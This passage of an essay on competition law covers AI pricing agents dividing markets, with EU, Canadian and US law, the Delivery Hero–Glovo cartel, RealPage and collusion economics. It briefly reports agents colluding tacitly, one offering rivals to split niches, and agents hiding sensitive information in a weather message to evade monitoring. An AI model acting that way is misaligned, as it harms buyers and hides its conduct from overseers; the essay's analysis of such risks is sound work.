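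On 23 February 2026 the agencies invited comments on a possible replacement, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC asked which new technologies and business models needed guidance, and gave algorithmic pricing as an example. The agencies were still working on the update in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts what the update should cover (*The Prompt*, 2026). Several wanted the agencies to bring back safe harbours, conditions under which firms can expect the agencies to leave them alone. Others asked about pricing algorithms that use rivals' private data. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published a draft.

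In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that had filed a brief in the American Airlines case, asked its panel about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most panellists opposed a special exemption but saw value in guidance, such as prompt business review letters, in which the Department of Justice responds to a firm's proposed conduct (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One panellist objected to weighing lost competition against safety at all, arguing that Supreme Court precedent may not allow benefits of another kind to offset harm to competition.

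## When does competition law approve specialization agreements?

American courts have mostly drawn this boundary case by case. The European Union and Canada have written parts of it into legislation that lets rivals divide production under stated conditions. The EU's version is the most useful for telling specialization from market allocation because it treats who makes a product separately from who sells it.

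### The treaty's ban and its four conditions

Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* bans agreements between firms that may affect trade between member states and have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". Its examples include agreements that "share markets or sources of supply". If an agreement restricts competition by object, enforcers don't have to prove that it harmed anyone. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors generally treat market sharing as a restriction by object.

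So far this resembles the US per se rule, but Article 101(3) allows an exception for any type of agreement that meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to the monopoly split of A at unit costs of 40 and 60, assuming the agents' owners had agreed to it.

| Condition | What the firms must show | The split of A |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gains | Better production or distribution, or technical or economic progress | Perhaps, since the cheaper agent makes every unit |
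| Fair share for consumers | Buyers gain enough to outweigh the lost competition | No, buyers lose 211 |
| Indispensability | The gains require every restriction in the agreement | No, the cheaper agent could win the sales by competing |
| No elimination of competition | Competition survives for a substantial part of the products | No, one seller remains |

That split raised total welfare by 78, but this isn't enough to justify the owners' agreement, which has to meet all four conditions. Under the guidelines, savings from cutting output or allocating markets aren't enough either. The guidelines also treat savings in variable costs as more likely to reach buyers than savings in fixed costs. A bakery has a reason to sell more loaves if the next loaf costs less to make, but not if its rent falls.

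### What the EU exempts in advance

Proving the four conditions separately for every agreement would be slow and uncertain. The EU therefore uses block exemptions, regulations that clear a whole category of agreements in advance. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1067* (2023) does this for specialization agreements and applies until 30 June 2035. It covers three types:

- **Unilateral specialization:** one firm wholly or partly stops making a product, or agrees not to start, and buys it from another.
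- **Reciprocal specialization:** each firm gives up a different product and buys it from the other.
- **Joint production:** the firms make a product together, and neither has to stop making anything on its own.

For unilateral and reciprocal specialization, the firms must already be active on the same product market, though not necessarily in the same places. They don't have to close factories.

The purchases are part of the definition. If two firms each stop making a product but buy nothing from each other, they don't have a specialization agreement under the regulation, however much money they save. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, agents could only choose how much to make, so no division they reached could have qualified.

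### Why the firm that stops making a product should still sell it

The Commission requires supply and purchase obligations so that firms can concentrate production without one of them "leaving the market downstream of production entirely". The firm that stops making the product still competes in selling it.

The market for product A shows how much difference this can make. As before, unit costs are 40 for Agent 1 and 50 for Agent 2. Suppose Agent 1 now makes every unit, while Agent 2 buys from it and resells. Both still choose how much to sell as Cournot competitors.

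| Product A | Price | Units | Consumer surplus | Profits | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent makes and sells its own | 63.3 | 73.3 | 1,344 | 1,444 | 2,789 |
| Agent 1 makes all, only Agent 1 sells | 70 | 60 | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Agent 1 makes all, Agent 2 buys at 40 and resells | 60 | 80 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Agent 1 makes all, Agent 2 buys at 50 and resells | 63.3 | 73.3 | 1,344 | 1,711 | 3,056 |
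| Agent 1 makes all, Agent 2 buys at 60 and resells | 66.7 | 66.7 | 1,111 | 1,778 | 2,889 |

Agent 1 makes everything in the last four rows, yet buyers' surplus ranges from 900 to 1,600.

Buyers benefit only if Agent 2 pays less than 50 for product A, which is what it used to cost Agent 2 to make. But the agents' combined profit rises with that price until the price reaches 70, where Agent 2 sells nothing and the monopoly returns. Since product B mirrors product A, both agents would gain from charging each other high prices.

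The regulation does not limit what the parties charge each other. A price chosen to stop resale might count as an indirect limit on sales, which would remove the exemption, but someone would have to show that the price was chosen for that purpose. A supply obligation alone therefore gives little protection in a market with only two sellers.

The exemption doesn't cover such markets, though, because it applies only if the parties' combined share is at most 20%. When other firms hold at least 80% of the market, parties that inflate each other's costs mostly lose customers to those firms. If the parties use the product as an input, the limit also applies to their share of the market for what they make from it. Two phone makers that specialize in different chips for their own phones would need a combined share of at most 20% in both chips and phones.

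### Two bakeries

Suppose two bakeries supply shops in a region where shops buy €50 million of bread a year. Each sells a million loaves and a million bags of rolls at about €2 each, so together they have €8 million of sales, or 16% of the market. A loaf costs the first bakery €1.00 to make and the second €1.20, and the costs are reversed for a bag of rolls.

They agree that the first will bake all the loaves and the second all the rolls. Each stops baking the other product, buys it from the other at €1.10, and sells both products under its own name and at its own prices to any shop that wants them. If volumes stay the same, they save a combined €400,000 a year, before the cost of moving bread between them. The exemption covers this arrangement, which is called reciprocal specialization.

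Now suppose the bakeries leave out the purchases, so that the first sells only loaves and the second only rolls. Production is unchanged and the saving is at least as large, but shops that could get loaf prices from both bakeries can now get them from only one. The bakeries have divided the market by product, and they would struggle to show that this is indispensable when the earlier agreement saved nearly as much and kept both of them selling both products.

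Other bakers hold 84% of the market, so shops might lose very little. Even so, the agreement wouldn't qualify for the Commission's lenient treatment of minor agreements, which doesn't extend to restrictions by object. The grocers in *Topco* had a similar complaint about US law.

Other changes to the agreement have different consequences.

| Change | Result under the regulation |
|---|---|
| They agree how many loaves one will bake for the other | Still exempt |
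| They agree how many loaves each will sell to shops | Whole agreement loses the exemption |
| They agree on prices to shops while selling separately | Whole agreement loses the exemption |
| One takes the shops in the north, the other those in the south | Whole agreement loses the exemption |
| Their combined share first passes 20% in 2028 | Exempt until the end of 2030 |
| Their combined share is 30% from the start | No exemption, and no presumption that the agreement is illegal |

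The Commission classifies price fixing, limits on output or sales, and the allocation of markets or customers as "hardcore" restrictions. An agreement that contains any of them loses the exemption, whatever the parties' market share.

Bakeries with a 30% share would need an individual assessment. One risk listed in the European Commission's guidelines is that specialization can make later collusion easier, because firms that buy from each other have more of their costs in common. Here, the difference between the two bakeries' costs per loaf would shrink from 20 cents to 10. Each bakery's orders would also show the other roughly how much it expected to sell. These effects matter little at a 16% share, but they could matter a good deal if the two bakeries supplied most of the region.

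Agreements within the 20% ceiling are presumed to benefit buyers, and nobody checks whether the two bakeries' customers actually benefited. The Commission and national authorities can still withdraw the exemption from a particular agreement, for instance when the market is highly concentrated and the other suppliers also have specialization agreements.

### Canada weighs each agreement separately

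In Canada, which has no general presumption of this kind, firms can ask the Competition Tribunal to register a specialization agreement under sections 85 to 90 of the Government of Canada's *Competition Act* (1985). Registration exempts the agreement from the criminal ban on conspiracies and from the main civil rule on agreements that lessen competition.

Under the Canadian definition, each party must agree to stop producing an article or service that it currently produces, on condition that the others do the same. The parties may also agree to buy exclusively from each other, but need not. An agreement in which one firm stops producing A and the other stops producing B, with no commitment to buy from each other, therefore fits the Canadian definition but not the European one.

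Such a swap still has to pass the Tribunal's test. The efficiency gains must exceed and offset the effects of the lost competition, and the firms must be unlikely to achieve those gains without the agreement. Every firm must have joined without coercion. The Tribunal must consider whether the gains would significantly increase exports or replace imports, and it can't count a mere redistribution of income as a gain.

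This is close to Williamson's trade-off, with no separate requirement that consumers get a fair share. At unit costs of 40 and 60, the monopoly split might therefore have a chance of approval in Canada, but not in the EU. The result would depend on how much weight the Tribunal gave to the 211 that buyers lose, which the section doesn't specify. The Tribunal could also reject the split because competition might have brought the same saving.

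If the Tribunal finds that an agreement passes but would leave no substantial competition, it can delay registration until another change restores some competition, such as a sale of assets, wider patent licensing, lower tariffs or the end of an import quota. Suppose a foreign seller could deliver a unit of A for 45 plus a tariff of 30. At 75, it couldn't undercut a monopolist charging 70. If the government cut the tariff to 10, the monopolist would have to charge just under 55, and buyers' surplus would rise from 900 to about 2,025. Buyers would then be better off than when both domestic agents competed behind the high tariff.

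Firms have probably not used these provisions often, though no official count of registrations is readily available. Industry Canada's *Strategic Alliances under the Competition Act* (1995), a bulletin from the competition authority of the time, points out that the provisions cover only existing production, while many alliances involve future products or broader cooperation. Firms may also not want to put their plans before a tribunal or have their agreements listed in a public register.

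In 2023 Parliament repealed a similar efficiency exception for other agreements between competitors, but the specialization provisions were still in force in June 2026.

### Delivery Hero and Glovo divide Europe

The food-delivery cartel mentioned at the start had none of the features that earn approval in the EU. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (2025) describes how the two companies went from competing to dividing up countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

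Delivery Hero bought a minority stake in Glovo in July 2018. Their shareholders' agreement barred each from hiring the other's key staff, and in October they agreed not to solicit any of each other's employees except riders. From September they also exchanged information about prices, capacity, costs and strategy. The exchanges dwindled in December, partly because the companies disagreed about where each should expand.

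In January 2020 Glovo accepted the principle that it and Delivery Hero would stop competing. Each stayed out of countries where the other was present, and they coordinated over who would enter countries where neither was. Where they already overlapped, they bought and sold businesses to remove the overlap. To an outsider, many of these steps could have looked like ordinary decisions about where to do business.

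Owning part of a rival isn't illegal in itself under EU law, but it can weaken the owner's reason to compete. If entering a country would earn the investor 3 and cost the rival 8, an investor with a 40% stake would bear 3.2 of the rival's loss, so it would rather stay out. The rival owns no part of the investor and would still gain by entering the investor's countries, so a one-sided stake alone can't explain why both firms stay out of each other's countries.

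Claims Journal (2025) reports that the shareholding agreement also provided seats on Glovo's board, and that the Commission saw the stake as a key tool for coordination. According to the Commission's summary, the companies used their shareholding relationship to make the conduct possible. Delivery Hero took full control of Glovo in July 2022, which ended the infringement because the two companies were no longer separate competitors.

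Delivery Hero and Glovo divided the diners between them, and neither supplied the other with anything to resell. The EU exemption does cover the preparation of services, including building or running a platform through which firms will later serve customers. Small delivery companies could therefore specialize in different parts of a shared platform and keep competing for diners in the same cities.

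The Commission treated the market sharing as a restriction by object, so it didn't have to prove that meal prices rose. Its summary includes no estimate of customers' losses. Both companies settled, so the case didn't test an efficiency defence.

Delivery Hero had to pay €223.3 million of the €329 million fine and Glovo €105.7 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Commission to fine two meal delivery companies for cartel behaviour*. Both amounts include a 10% reduction for settling. The Commission started from each company's sales and then had to cut Glovo's fine to the legal maximum of 10% of its worldwide turnover, so the difference between the two amounts doesn't show which company was more to blame.

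## Can a division be unlawful if nobody agreed to it?

Delivery Hero and Glovo had agreed to stop competing. Two agents can learn to leave each other's products alone without an agreement, and their owners may not notice the split. In that case the division probably doesn't break cartel law in the United States or the EU, however much it harms buyers.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition, but without reaching an agreement. This test is looser but still requires some contact between the firms, direct or through a third party. The OECD (2025), in a paper on AI and competition, summarizes EU case law as requiring "a meeting of minds". Firms may adapt to what their rivals do, or are likely to do, as long as each decides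 for itself.

The law therefore permits some of what economists call collusion. If Agent 1 stays out of B only because it expects that Agent 2 would retaliate in A, the pair is colluding by Harrington's definition. A US court would call it conscious parallelism, which is lawful by itself. A seller with only one or two rivals can't avoid noticing them, and courts have been reluctant to punish it for taking them into account.

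### The telephone companies that stayed home

The closest U.S. precedent is the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). The break-up of AT&T in 1984 left regional monopolies in local telephone service. In 1996 Congress withdrew its approval of those monopolies and required the companies to help new competitors enter their markets. The companies could now also compete in each other's regions, but they mostly stayed in their own.

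Customers sued, alleging that the companies had agreed to keep to their own regions and to obstruct newcomers. An agreement to divide the regions would have been unlawful per se, so the case depended on whether the companies had made one. The customers had little evidence beyond the pattern, though they quoted one company's chief executive as saying that competing in a neighbour's region might earn a quick dollar but wouldn't be right.

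Justice Souter, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, held that customers who allege parallel conduct must add facts "suggesting agreement, as distinct from identical, independent action". He reasoned that companies used to a monopoly might stay in their own regions and expect their neighbours to do the same. The customers also hadn't claimed that entering a neighbour's region would have been more profitable than the companies' other opportunities. Justice Stevens dissented and would have required the companies to respond to the allegation.

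Part of Souter's explanation is not entirely innocent, because a company that stays in its own territory expecting its neighbours to do the same is already partway to tacit collusion. But the Court decided only what customers must allege before a judge makes the defendants pay to produce documents, so it didn't have to find the division efficient or harmless.

Buyers who complained only that one agent had dropped A and the other had dropped B would lose in the same way, because a cost difference could explain both exits. The best evidence of an agreement would be in the agents' instructions and logs, which buyers normally can't get until a judge has let their case proceed. Competition authorities, however, can demand such records during an investigation.

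### What turns parallel conduct into evidence of agreement?

American lawyers call the additional facts "plus factors". Courts have no fixed list and weigh the factors together. The table shows how the usual ones apply to the split of A and B at unit costs of 40 and 50.

| Plus factor | What it could look like with agents | How much it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Motive to collude | Each agent earns 1,800 a round after the split instead of 1,444 | Little, since every seller would like a monopoly |
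| Conduct against a firm's own interest unless rivals agreed | Agent 2 could make A for 50 but ignores it at a price of 70 | Some, but fear of retaliation or a failure to learn could also explain it |
| Contact between rivals | Messages between the agents or their owners before the split | A great deal, if the messages concern who will sell what |
| Exchange of confidential information | Both owners send their costs and plans to one vendor | A great deal, and the exchange may itself be illegal |
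| Sudden change without an ordinary cause | Both agents withdraw in the same week while costs and demand are steady | Some, unless both had just installed the same update |
| A market that makes collusion easy | Two sellers, visible prices and fast reactions | Little, since many online markets fit the description |

Acting against self-interest is weaker evidence of an agreement when software does it than when people do. If a company's managers ignore an obviously profitable product for years, a court may reasonably suspect an undisclosed reason. An agent that ignores the same product may just be relying on an outdated note.

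Contact between software agents is easier to prove than a private conversation between two sales managers, provided that the owners keep the logs, because agents that negotiate in text usually leave a transcript. An agent's private note about retaliation may show what it expected, but the note isn't a communication with anyone.

### When people agree and agents carry it out

Using agents to carry out an agreement between their owners does not change whether the agreement is legal. In a 2016 British case, two online sellers of posters agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the agreement. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, calls conduct of this type "unambiguously illegal". It would also be illegal for the owners of the two agents to agree to split A and B and then write the split into the agents' prompts.

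An owner who decides alone to keep its agent out of B has not made an agreement with anyone. But if the other owner's prompt tells its agent to stay out of the first owner's market, investigators have good reason to ask whether the two owners discussed the division.

### When rivals use the same vendor

The hardest recent cases concern rivals that buy software from the same company. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The U.S. government sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants the following January. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on one of them, Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 homes, sets out two theories. One is that landlords unlawfully shared private data, such as the terms of new leases, for use in each other's pricing. The other is that each landlord agreed with RealPage to align its pricing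 with its competitors', because landlords who adopt the software "understand this likely effect".

Under the second theory, the landlords never have to meet. Each landlord makes an agreement with the vendor, and its knowledge of what the software does meets much of what else the theory requires.

Renters brought their own case, and in December 2023 the judge let their main claims go ahead. He gave particular weight to evidence that each landlord gave RealPage its private data knowing that rivals would do the same. A landlord acting alone would have little reason to help its rivals set their rents, so here conduct against self-interest did suggest an agreement.

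Most of the litigation has since ended in settlements:

- In November 2025 the department proposed terms for RealPage, in *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information*. RealPage would stop using rivals' private data to set rents, train its models only on private data at least 12 months old, and remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts.
- In July 2026 the department proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge that would let officials inspect the company's own pricing code.
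- In October 2026 a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement site.
- Several states are still suing RealPage. In September they told the court that the federal deal doesn't dispose of their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

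Because the companies settled, no trial has tested whether using the software amounted to an agreement.

Hotel guests in Las Vegas lost a similar argument. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, decided in August 2025, competing hotels had each licensed the same price-recommendation software. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, accepted that hotels would break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations. But according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic pricing*, the guests had dropped that claim on appeal. They argued instead that the separate licences had together raised room prices. The court held that buying the software, whose recommendations the hotels were free to ignore, didn't in itself restrain trade.

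The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in December 2025, as Law360 reported, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it on 20 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The American Antitrust Institute, in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, had objected that the ruling exempts a whole category of agreements from the rule of reason. The objection is serious, but *Gibson* and RealPage are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the landlords allegedly supplied private data that was used to set one another's prices, while the guests' case on appeal didn't depend on any such exchange.

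When AI agents divide a market, the vendor may be the company that makes their underlying model. Lin and colleagues paired copies of the same model, but each copy saw only market prices and its own results. A model maker in that position resembles the vendor in *Gibson*, because it sells both firms the same tool and passes no information between them. The RealPage settlement terms wouldn't have prevented the agents from dividing the market either, since neither agent had its rival's private data.

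The OECD lists reliance on a common model provider among the factors that raise the risk of collusion, but such reliance is almost worthless as evidence of an agreement. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), an opinion from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. With so few suppliers, many rivals will share one without having planned anything.

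### When agents send each other messages

In Anthropic's pricing game, one agent offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. If a sales manager sent a rival that offer and the rival accepted, the two firms would have formed a cartel. It would be odd if firms could escape liability by having software send the messages. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that regulators have held the business that deploys the technology responsible for compliance.

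The law is less clear about what the firm has to know. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's top court considered Lithuanian travel agencies whose shared booking system had sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. Sending the message wasn't enough to prove that an agency had joined in, but a court could presume it had if the agency knew of the message and didn't publicly distance itself or otherwise object. An AI agent may be the only recipient that reads an offer. If what it reads doesn't count as the firm's knowledge, the law gives owners a bad incentive to leave the logs unread.

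Reading the agents' messages may not reveal whether they shared sensitive information. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents told not to share such information learned to hide it in an innocuous-looking message about the weather.

### When agents only learn

If two agents never communicate or share private data, and their owners agreed on nothing, an American court has no agreement to find, and the EU's requirement of contact probably isn't met either. Perfect records would only confirm that nobody had agreed, so the OECD seems too hopeful when it describes the challenge here as one of evidence, of identifying intent and foreseeability. Later in the same paper, it accepts that autonomous learning "undermines conventional legal notions of intent and agreement", which is more accurate.

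Some authorities can act without an agreement. The FTC can act against "unfair methods of competition", but in 1984 an appeals court stopped it from condemning parallel practices by makers of a petrol additive. The court required evidence of an anticompetitive purpose, or the absence of a legitimate independent reason for the conduct. A real cost advantage would be such a reason. In the UK, the CMA can use a market investigation to remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding.

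### Should the outcome be enough?

People who want to change the law can point to the buyers' losses. When both agents can make A for 50, the monopoly split costs buyers 486 a round whether the owners planned it or the agents drifted into it. They can add that the owners choose the software, decide what it maximizes and keep the profit. If only agreements count, a firm that wants a monopoly does best to install a capable learning agent and avoid finding out what it does.

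Liability could depend on more than the outcome. The OECD has suggested considering whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented what its algorithm did. Harrington goes further and would prohibit programs with strategies that punish a rival for competing. He argues that the law looks for communication because courts can't observe what managers are thinking, but they can examine a program. Under his rule, an agent that left B because of its costs would be safe, but one that stayed out under threat would not.

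The opposing argument is that firms need a rule they can follow. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked in 1988 how anyone could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. An order about territories would be even stranger, because the judge would have to tell a firm to enter a market. An owner required to ensure that its agent never ended up in a divided market might have to sell some products at a loss.

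Punishing the pattern would also catch much efficient specialization, more than an equivalent rule on prices would, because every firm is absent from almost every market. Suppose 1,000 pairs of agents have divided their products, and in 50 of them only the fear of retaliation keeps the agents from competing. A test that catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 would flag 45 pairs correctly and 95 incorrectly, so about two thirds of the flagged pairs would be innocent. The fines that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried had this fault.

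This is a strong argument against fines, damages and prison sentences for outcomes alone. It is weaker against orders that only change what happens next, like those that can follow a UK market investigation, because a mistaken order doesn't punish anyone for conduct they couldn't have recognized as wrong. Such an order can still be expensive if it moves production to the firm with higher costs.

### Authorities are mostly looking at prices

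None of the main official documents treats agents' division of markets as a separate problem in its discussion of collusion. The OECD says algorithms might help firms coordinate market shares, among other things, but its enforcement examples concern pricing, and it calls tacit coordination by self-learning systems hypothetical so far. The CMA also writes about prices. Its current investigation of Hilton, IHG and Marriott concerns information the hotel chains allegedly shared through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*. Stephenson Harwood notes that the EU has made no infringement decisions in this area, though the Commission has confirmed several investigations into algorithmic pricing and coordination through data.

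The French opinion, adopted on 17 July 2026, deals most directly with AI agents. Companies told the Autorité de la concurrence that sellers' agents might coordinate tacitly, particularly on prices, if only a few different agents were in use. The authority concluded that agents' role was still too limited for algorithmic cartels to form, because agents couldn't yet negotiate or truly act for a buyer on their own. It recommended enforcing existing law and, if more was needed, trying guidelines before new legislation. Most of the companies and organizations it consulted also preferred a stable legal framework.

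That conclusion is reasonable for the shopping agents at the centre of the opinion, but it offers little reassurance about divided markets. An agent that decides how much of each product to sell can stop selling one without negotiating with anyone, as Lin and colleagues' agents did. Authorities that look for rivals' prices moving together could miss a completed split, because each product then has only one seller and no rival price to compare.

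## Would an independent rival stay out?

When a product has only one seller, we can calculate what the absent agent could have earned by entering if it cared only about its own profit and feared no retaliation. A loss would be enough to explain its absence, but if entry would have been profitable, something other than cost is keeping it out. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) proposes a test of this kind, which compares a second seller's profit with the cost of entry.

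In the market for A, Agent 1 sells 60 units at 70, and Agent 2 could make A for 50. Agent 2's most profitable quantity is 50 − 60/2, or 20 units. If it sold them, the price would fall to 60, and Agent 2 would earn 10 per unit, or 200 in total. If Agent 1 then cut back to its Cournot quantity, Agent 2 would earn 356 in every later round. An independent Agent 2 would therefore enter. But if Agent 1 were selling 100 units at just under 50, Agent 2's most profitable quantity would be zero, and it would have reason to stay out.

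The test detects restraint, which is not always inefficient. If Agent 2's cost of making A were 60, Agent 2 would still earn 50 in the first round and 89 in each later round by entering. The monopoly split therefore fails the test at those costs, although it raises total welfare.

### What retaliation has to cost

Agent 2 may pass up the 200 because entering A puts its monopoly in B at risk. Under the split, each agent earns 1,800 a round. If Agent 2 enters A while it still has B to itself, it earns 2,000 in that round. Agent 1 then enters B, and from the next round each earns 1,444, the Cournot profit from both products.

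How the agent weighs these amounts depends on its discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit a round from now. Staying out is at least as good as entering if

1,800/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,000 + 1,444δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 1,800 ≥ 2,000 − 556δ, so δ must be at least 200/556, or 0.36.

A threshold of 0.36 requires little patience. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, notes that δ equals 1/(1 + R) if R is the interest rate per round and firms can borrow and lend freely. The threshold therefore corresponds to an interest rate of 178% per round. If rounds last a day or an hour, almost any agent that takes later profits into account will have a discount factor above it. An agent that maximizes only the current round's profit has a discount factor of zero, so no threat would keep it out.

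Ivaldi and colleagues say that retaliation works only if it costs the deviating firm enough and the other firm wants to carry it out. The second condition is easy to meet here, because retaliating only means resuming the competition that the split had suspended. Agent 1 earns 356 a round by entering B, even if it has no interest in punishing anyone.

| Unit costs | Profit per round, split | Extra profit in the round of entry | Profit per round afterwards | Lowest δ that sustains the split |
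|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1,250 | 313 | 1,111 | 0.69 |
| 49 and 50 | 1,301 | 300 | 1,134 | 0.64 |
| 40 and 50 | 1,800 | 200 | 1,444 | 0.36 |
| 40 and 60 | 1,800 | 50 | 1,511 | 0.15 |

The threshold falls as the cost gap widens, because a higher-cost entrant has less to gain from breaking the split. If an owner proves that each agent kept the product it makes more cheaply, that shows the division could be efficient, but the same cost differences would also make a harmful allocation easier to sustain.

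Within a single market, cost differences usually have the opposite effect. Suppose two firms with costs of 40 and 50 share a fixed number of sales equally at a price of 70. Per unit sold in the market, the cheaper firm earns 15 a round by sharing. It could instead earn 30 for one round by undercutting, and then 10 a round by holding its price just under 50. Sharing is worthwhile for the cheaper firm only if δ is at least 0.75, compared with 0.5 for firms with equal costs. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that balance between the firms returns if the other firm has the advantage in a second market, as Agent 2 does in B.

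### When the incumbent sees the entrant coming

The calculation so far assumes that Agent 1 can't react until the round after Agent 2 enters. Byford and Gans argue that in many industries an entrant has to set up first, so the incumbent has time to adjust. Whether that helps sustain a split depends on how the firms compete.

| Lowest δ that sustains the split, costs 40 and 50 | Incumbent is surprised | Incumbent adjusts at once |
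|---|---|---|
| Agents choose quantities | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Agents post prices for identical goods | 0.60 | 0 |

When agents choose quantities, warning Agent 1 about the entrant makes the split harder to sustain, because Agent 1 cuts its output and the entrant earns 356 immediately. When agents post prices, a surprise entrant could undercut the price of 70, take all 60 sales and earn 1,200. If Agent 1 expects the entry, it lowers its price to just under 50 and the entrant earns nothing.

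That last case is a problem for the test, because an independent rival that expects to earn nothing would also stay out. Byford and Gans emphasize that fierce competition makes this kind of collusion very stable. When competition is at its most fierce, the collusion also becomes indistinguishable from an independent decision to stay out. Anyone applying the test to pricing software therefore needs to know how quickly the incumbent can respond, as well as both agents' costs.

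The test also has to be applied to each agent's absence from the other's market. Suppose market A can support only one seller, while B could support two. Agent 2 has an innocent reason to stay out of A, but it could threaten to enter A at a temporary loss if Agent 1 enters B. Byford and Gans call this predatory entry. Agent 2's absence from A would pass the test, but Agent 1's absence from B would fail it.

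Threats of this sort rarely leave a record, but a case in South Australia is an exception. Rural Press published a newspaper that served the town of Mannum, on the Murray River. When a smaller publisher based in Waikerie began selling papers and advertising there, Rural Press drafted a letter in which it warned that it might expand into areas it had not traditionally served, and said it was writing "so there could be no misunderstanding our position". The Waikerie publisher promptly left Mannum. The Australian courts found an anticompetitive agreement and fined both companies. As Byford and Gans point out, the case began with a breach of the territorial division, and without that breach there would have been no letter to find.

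### Rivals that meet in several markets

Agents that could sell many products have many places to retaliate against each other. This helps them collude only under some conditions, which Bernheim and Whinston (1990) worked out in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*.

If the firms and the markets are all identical, meeting in more markets doesn't make collusion any easier or harder to sustain. Suppose two agents with costs of 50 both sell A and keep its price at 75 by making 25 units each. An agent that cheats gains 78 once and loses 69 in every later round. If they do the same in B, an agent can cheat in both markets, gaining 156 once and losing 139 in every later round. Both the gain and the loss double, so the lowest δ that sustains collusion is still 0.53.

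Differences between markets or firms change this, because a firm can use a strong threat in one market to support a weak one in another. Ivaldi and colleagues give an example with two firms that are alone in one market and face a third firm in another. In their model, two firms can sustain a high price if δ is at least 0.5, while three need 0.67. The first two firms can keep prices high in both markets once δ reaches 0.6 if they give the third firm a larger share of the market it is in and rely on the threat of a price war in both.

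When the firms' costs differ, each can also take the lead where it is stronger. Neubauer (1999), summarizing Bernheim and Whinston, says that such "spheres of influence" let firms sustain higher prices and profits. The split of A and B is an extreme version of this. Spagnolo (1999) says in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* that identical firms may also benefit from meeting in several markets if each extra unit of profit is worth less to a firm that already earns more, because of taxes or managers' pay, for instance. Losing two markets at once then hurts a firm more than twice as much as losing one.

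With equal costs, though, these agents could collude more easily by sharing both products at the monopoly price than by splitting them. Sharing earns each agent the same 1,250 a round but requires a δ of only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for the split. A split is easier to monitor because each agent only has to notice whether the other has entered its market, while an agent sharing a market has to check that its rival isn't selling slightly too much.

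Evidence from airlines fits the theory. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* estimates how far carriers take each other's profits into account when they set fares. Carriers that competed in few markets didn't cooperate, while those that competed in many achieved almost perfect coordination. But these carriers were flying the same routes, so the result is about how they set fares, not whether they stayed out of each other's markets.

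### Smooth and chunky ice cream

*The Ice Cream Split* (Sullivan, 2017) is the most direct attempt to test a division of products. It studied pints of "super-premium" ice cream in US supermarkets, a market that Ben & Jerry's and Häagen-Dazs dominated. Häagen-Dazs was known for smooth flavours such as vanilla and coffee, and Ben & Jerry's for chunky ones with pieces of chocolate, biscuit or nuts.

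Chocolate, coffee, strawberry and butter pecan made up 28.2% of Häagen-Dazs's sales in 2013. Ben & Jerry's made all four, but sold them only in its own ice cream shops or as the base for chunky flavours. The brands had also competed in both chunky and smooth flavours before. Häagen-Dazs launched a chunky range in 1992, and Ben & Jerry's later launched smooth flavours, which its co-founder Ben Cohen described as a response.

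That sounds like retaliation, but two brands with different strengths might also have drifted apart independently. Sullivan therefore estimated conduct parameters, numbers that summarize how much weight a firm's choices appear to put on its rival's profit. Each firm acts as if it were maximizing

own profit + θ × rival's profit,

with one θ for its choice of flavours and another for its prices. A θ of 0 means that the firm ignores its rival's losses, and a θ of 1 means that it behaves as if it owned both firms.

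The same reasoning applies to A and B. Agent 2's first unit of A would earn it 20, but would lower the price of each of Agent 1's 60 units by 0.5, costing Agent 1 30. A θ of two thirds is therefore enough to keep Agent 2 out. With equal costs of 50, the gain and the loss would both be 25, so keeping Agent 2 out would require a θ of at least 1. A positive θ need not mean that Agent 2 cares about Agent 1. In Sullivan's model, θ represents the fear of punishment, and it falls to zero if the firms place no value on the future.

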